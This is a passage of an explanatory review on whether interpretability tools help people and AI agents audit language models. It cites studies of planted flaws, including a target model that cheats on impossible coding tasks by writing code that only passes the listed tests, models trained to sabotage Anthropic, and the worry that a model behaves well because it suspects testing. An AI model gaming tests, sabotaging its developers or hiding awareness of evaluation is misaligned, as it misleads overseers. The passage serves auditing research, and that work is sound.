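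Sparse autoencoders made a large difference in one case. The target model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. The agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with the autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. The agent then asked the target about AI policy until it found the bias. The researchers chose this example from many combinations of tools and models, so some of the gap may be luck. Several other tools did better on the same target.

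In another case, the features were relevant to the flaw, but the agent didn't use them. The target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only worked for the listed test cases. The autoencoder showed a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. A more capable investigator might have followed up on that feature.

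*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for models with planted medical biases. All three internal tools helped agents discover biases about race, but altering the model's activations made biases about age harder to find.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI agent identified three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and didn't flag two harmless ones. The saboteurs hadn't been trained to hide what they were doing, so this was an easier task than the 2025 audit. The audit also tested the whole procedure rather than any single tool.

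### If people can't predict the model, what have they learned?

Researchers who favour prediction tests can argue that finding a flaw involves making a prediction. Someone who knows that a network relies on a hospital tag can predict how the network will respond when the tag appears on another X-ray. Adebayo and colleagues used this effect to decide which networks were flawed. If an explanation doesn't help people predict any of a model's outputs, it's hard to say what they have learned about the model. Earlier experiments showed that people's sense of understanding isn't a good substitute for testing their predictions.

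In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) applied such a test to three tools, including sparse autoencoders, that had helped AI agents in audits. Each of the four researchers had helped develop at least one of the tools, so they had no obvious reason to want a negative result.

The researchers began with odd behaviours that no one had planted. In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 replies. When they renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read each original conversation and judged, both with and without the tools, whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour.

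None of the tools helped. Across 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma, the researchers measured how reliably Opus ranked edits that changed the behaviour above those that didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The tools changed this score by −0.012 to +0.004, depending on the settings. Their output usually included both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For one tool, an explicit statement that one caused the other appeared for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

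Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones because narrow training leaves unusual traces. If researchers train a model to keep a secret word, for instance, an investigator can look for a concept that is active inside the model but absent from the conversation. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually in the prompt, among many other things that could have caused it. Success in an audit of planted flaws may therefore be weak evidence of how well a tool works on natural ones.

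One objection is that nobody needs a tool to predict the effect of an edit, because they can make the edit and see. Overseers need tools for questions they can't check this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested but didn't mention it. Karvonen and colleagues accept this, but argue that a tool's failure on questions with known answers is still a bad sign for questions without them, provided the two kinds of question are similar enough.

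### The case for experts with time and a question

The opposing view is that an explanation can be useful as a lead even if it doesn't immediately improve anyone's predictions of the model. The autoencoder features in *AuditBench* didn't reveal the target's view of regulation, but they gave the agent a reason to ask about it. Most prediction experiments rule out this kind of follow-up because participants get only a few minutes and a fixed set of examples, and can't test their ideas on new inputs.

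Average accuracy can also barely change when people discover the most important flaw. Suppose 1% of X-rays have the tag, and people who don't know about it mispredict the network's output on all of them. Learning about the tag would raise their overall accuracy by one percentage point. An experiment with 30 people per group, like the husky study, has a margin of error of about ten points and would almost certainly fail to detect this gain, even though the discovery could be reason enough to withdraw the network. A prediction test can show whether people have found this kind of flaw only if it includes enough inputs where the flaw changes the output.

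*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) measured both prediction and discovery. The researchers trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of those pieces. An AI agent saw ten decisions and wrote down what it thought the rule was. Another AI model then applied that rule to new cases. The table shows the results for models that were not trained to explain themselves. The last column gives a score out of 100 for naming the right pieces of information, with a penalty for naming wrong ones.

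| Help given to the agent | Decisions predicted | Naming what the rule uses |
|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 61.6 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9% | 73.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 78.4 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 63.2 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 60.2 |

Relevance patching, an attribution method related to gradients, raised people's prediction scores by less than five points but raised their scores for naming the information a rule uses by almost 17. For rules that used four pieces of information, the naming score rose from 34.0 to 56.7, while the prediction score rose by only 3.6 points. Someone who knows that a rule depends on a car's age and price still can't predict its decisions without knowing the cut-off values. But an overseer may only need to know whether a model uses a patient's race, and for that purpose the prediction score understates the benefit.

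The same results also support prediction tests. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing barely changed the scores for prediction or discovery, so a prediction test alone would not have missed a benefit for discovery. Zhong and colleagues don't claim that the results carry over to real audits, because the rules were artificial and the agents couldn't choose which cases to examine.

There is little evidence that experts benefit more than other people. Experts did no better than lay people at matching images to a unit, though they had only a short, fixed task. The 2025 audit teams worked for days with many tools, but Marks and colleagues did not compare them with a group that had the same data and no interpretability tools. The claim that experts with enough time can use these explanations is therefore mostly untested.

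It's also unclear how often tools give investigators leads they wouldn't have thought of on their own. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

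In those cases, however, someone had already noticed the strange behaviour. An overseer who doesn't know whether anything is wrong might benefit more from a tool that scans thousands of conversations and flags unusual activity inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues accept this as a real use, but their experiment didn't test it. Such a tool would also need to avoid producing too many false leads. One tool in *AuditBench* altered the target's activations to make it more honest, and the target then often reported faults it didn't have. Agents wasted time on these false reports, and their success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.
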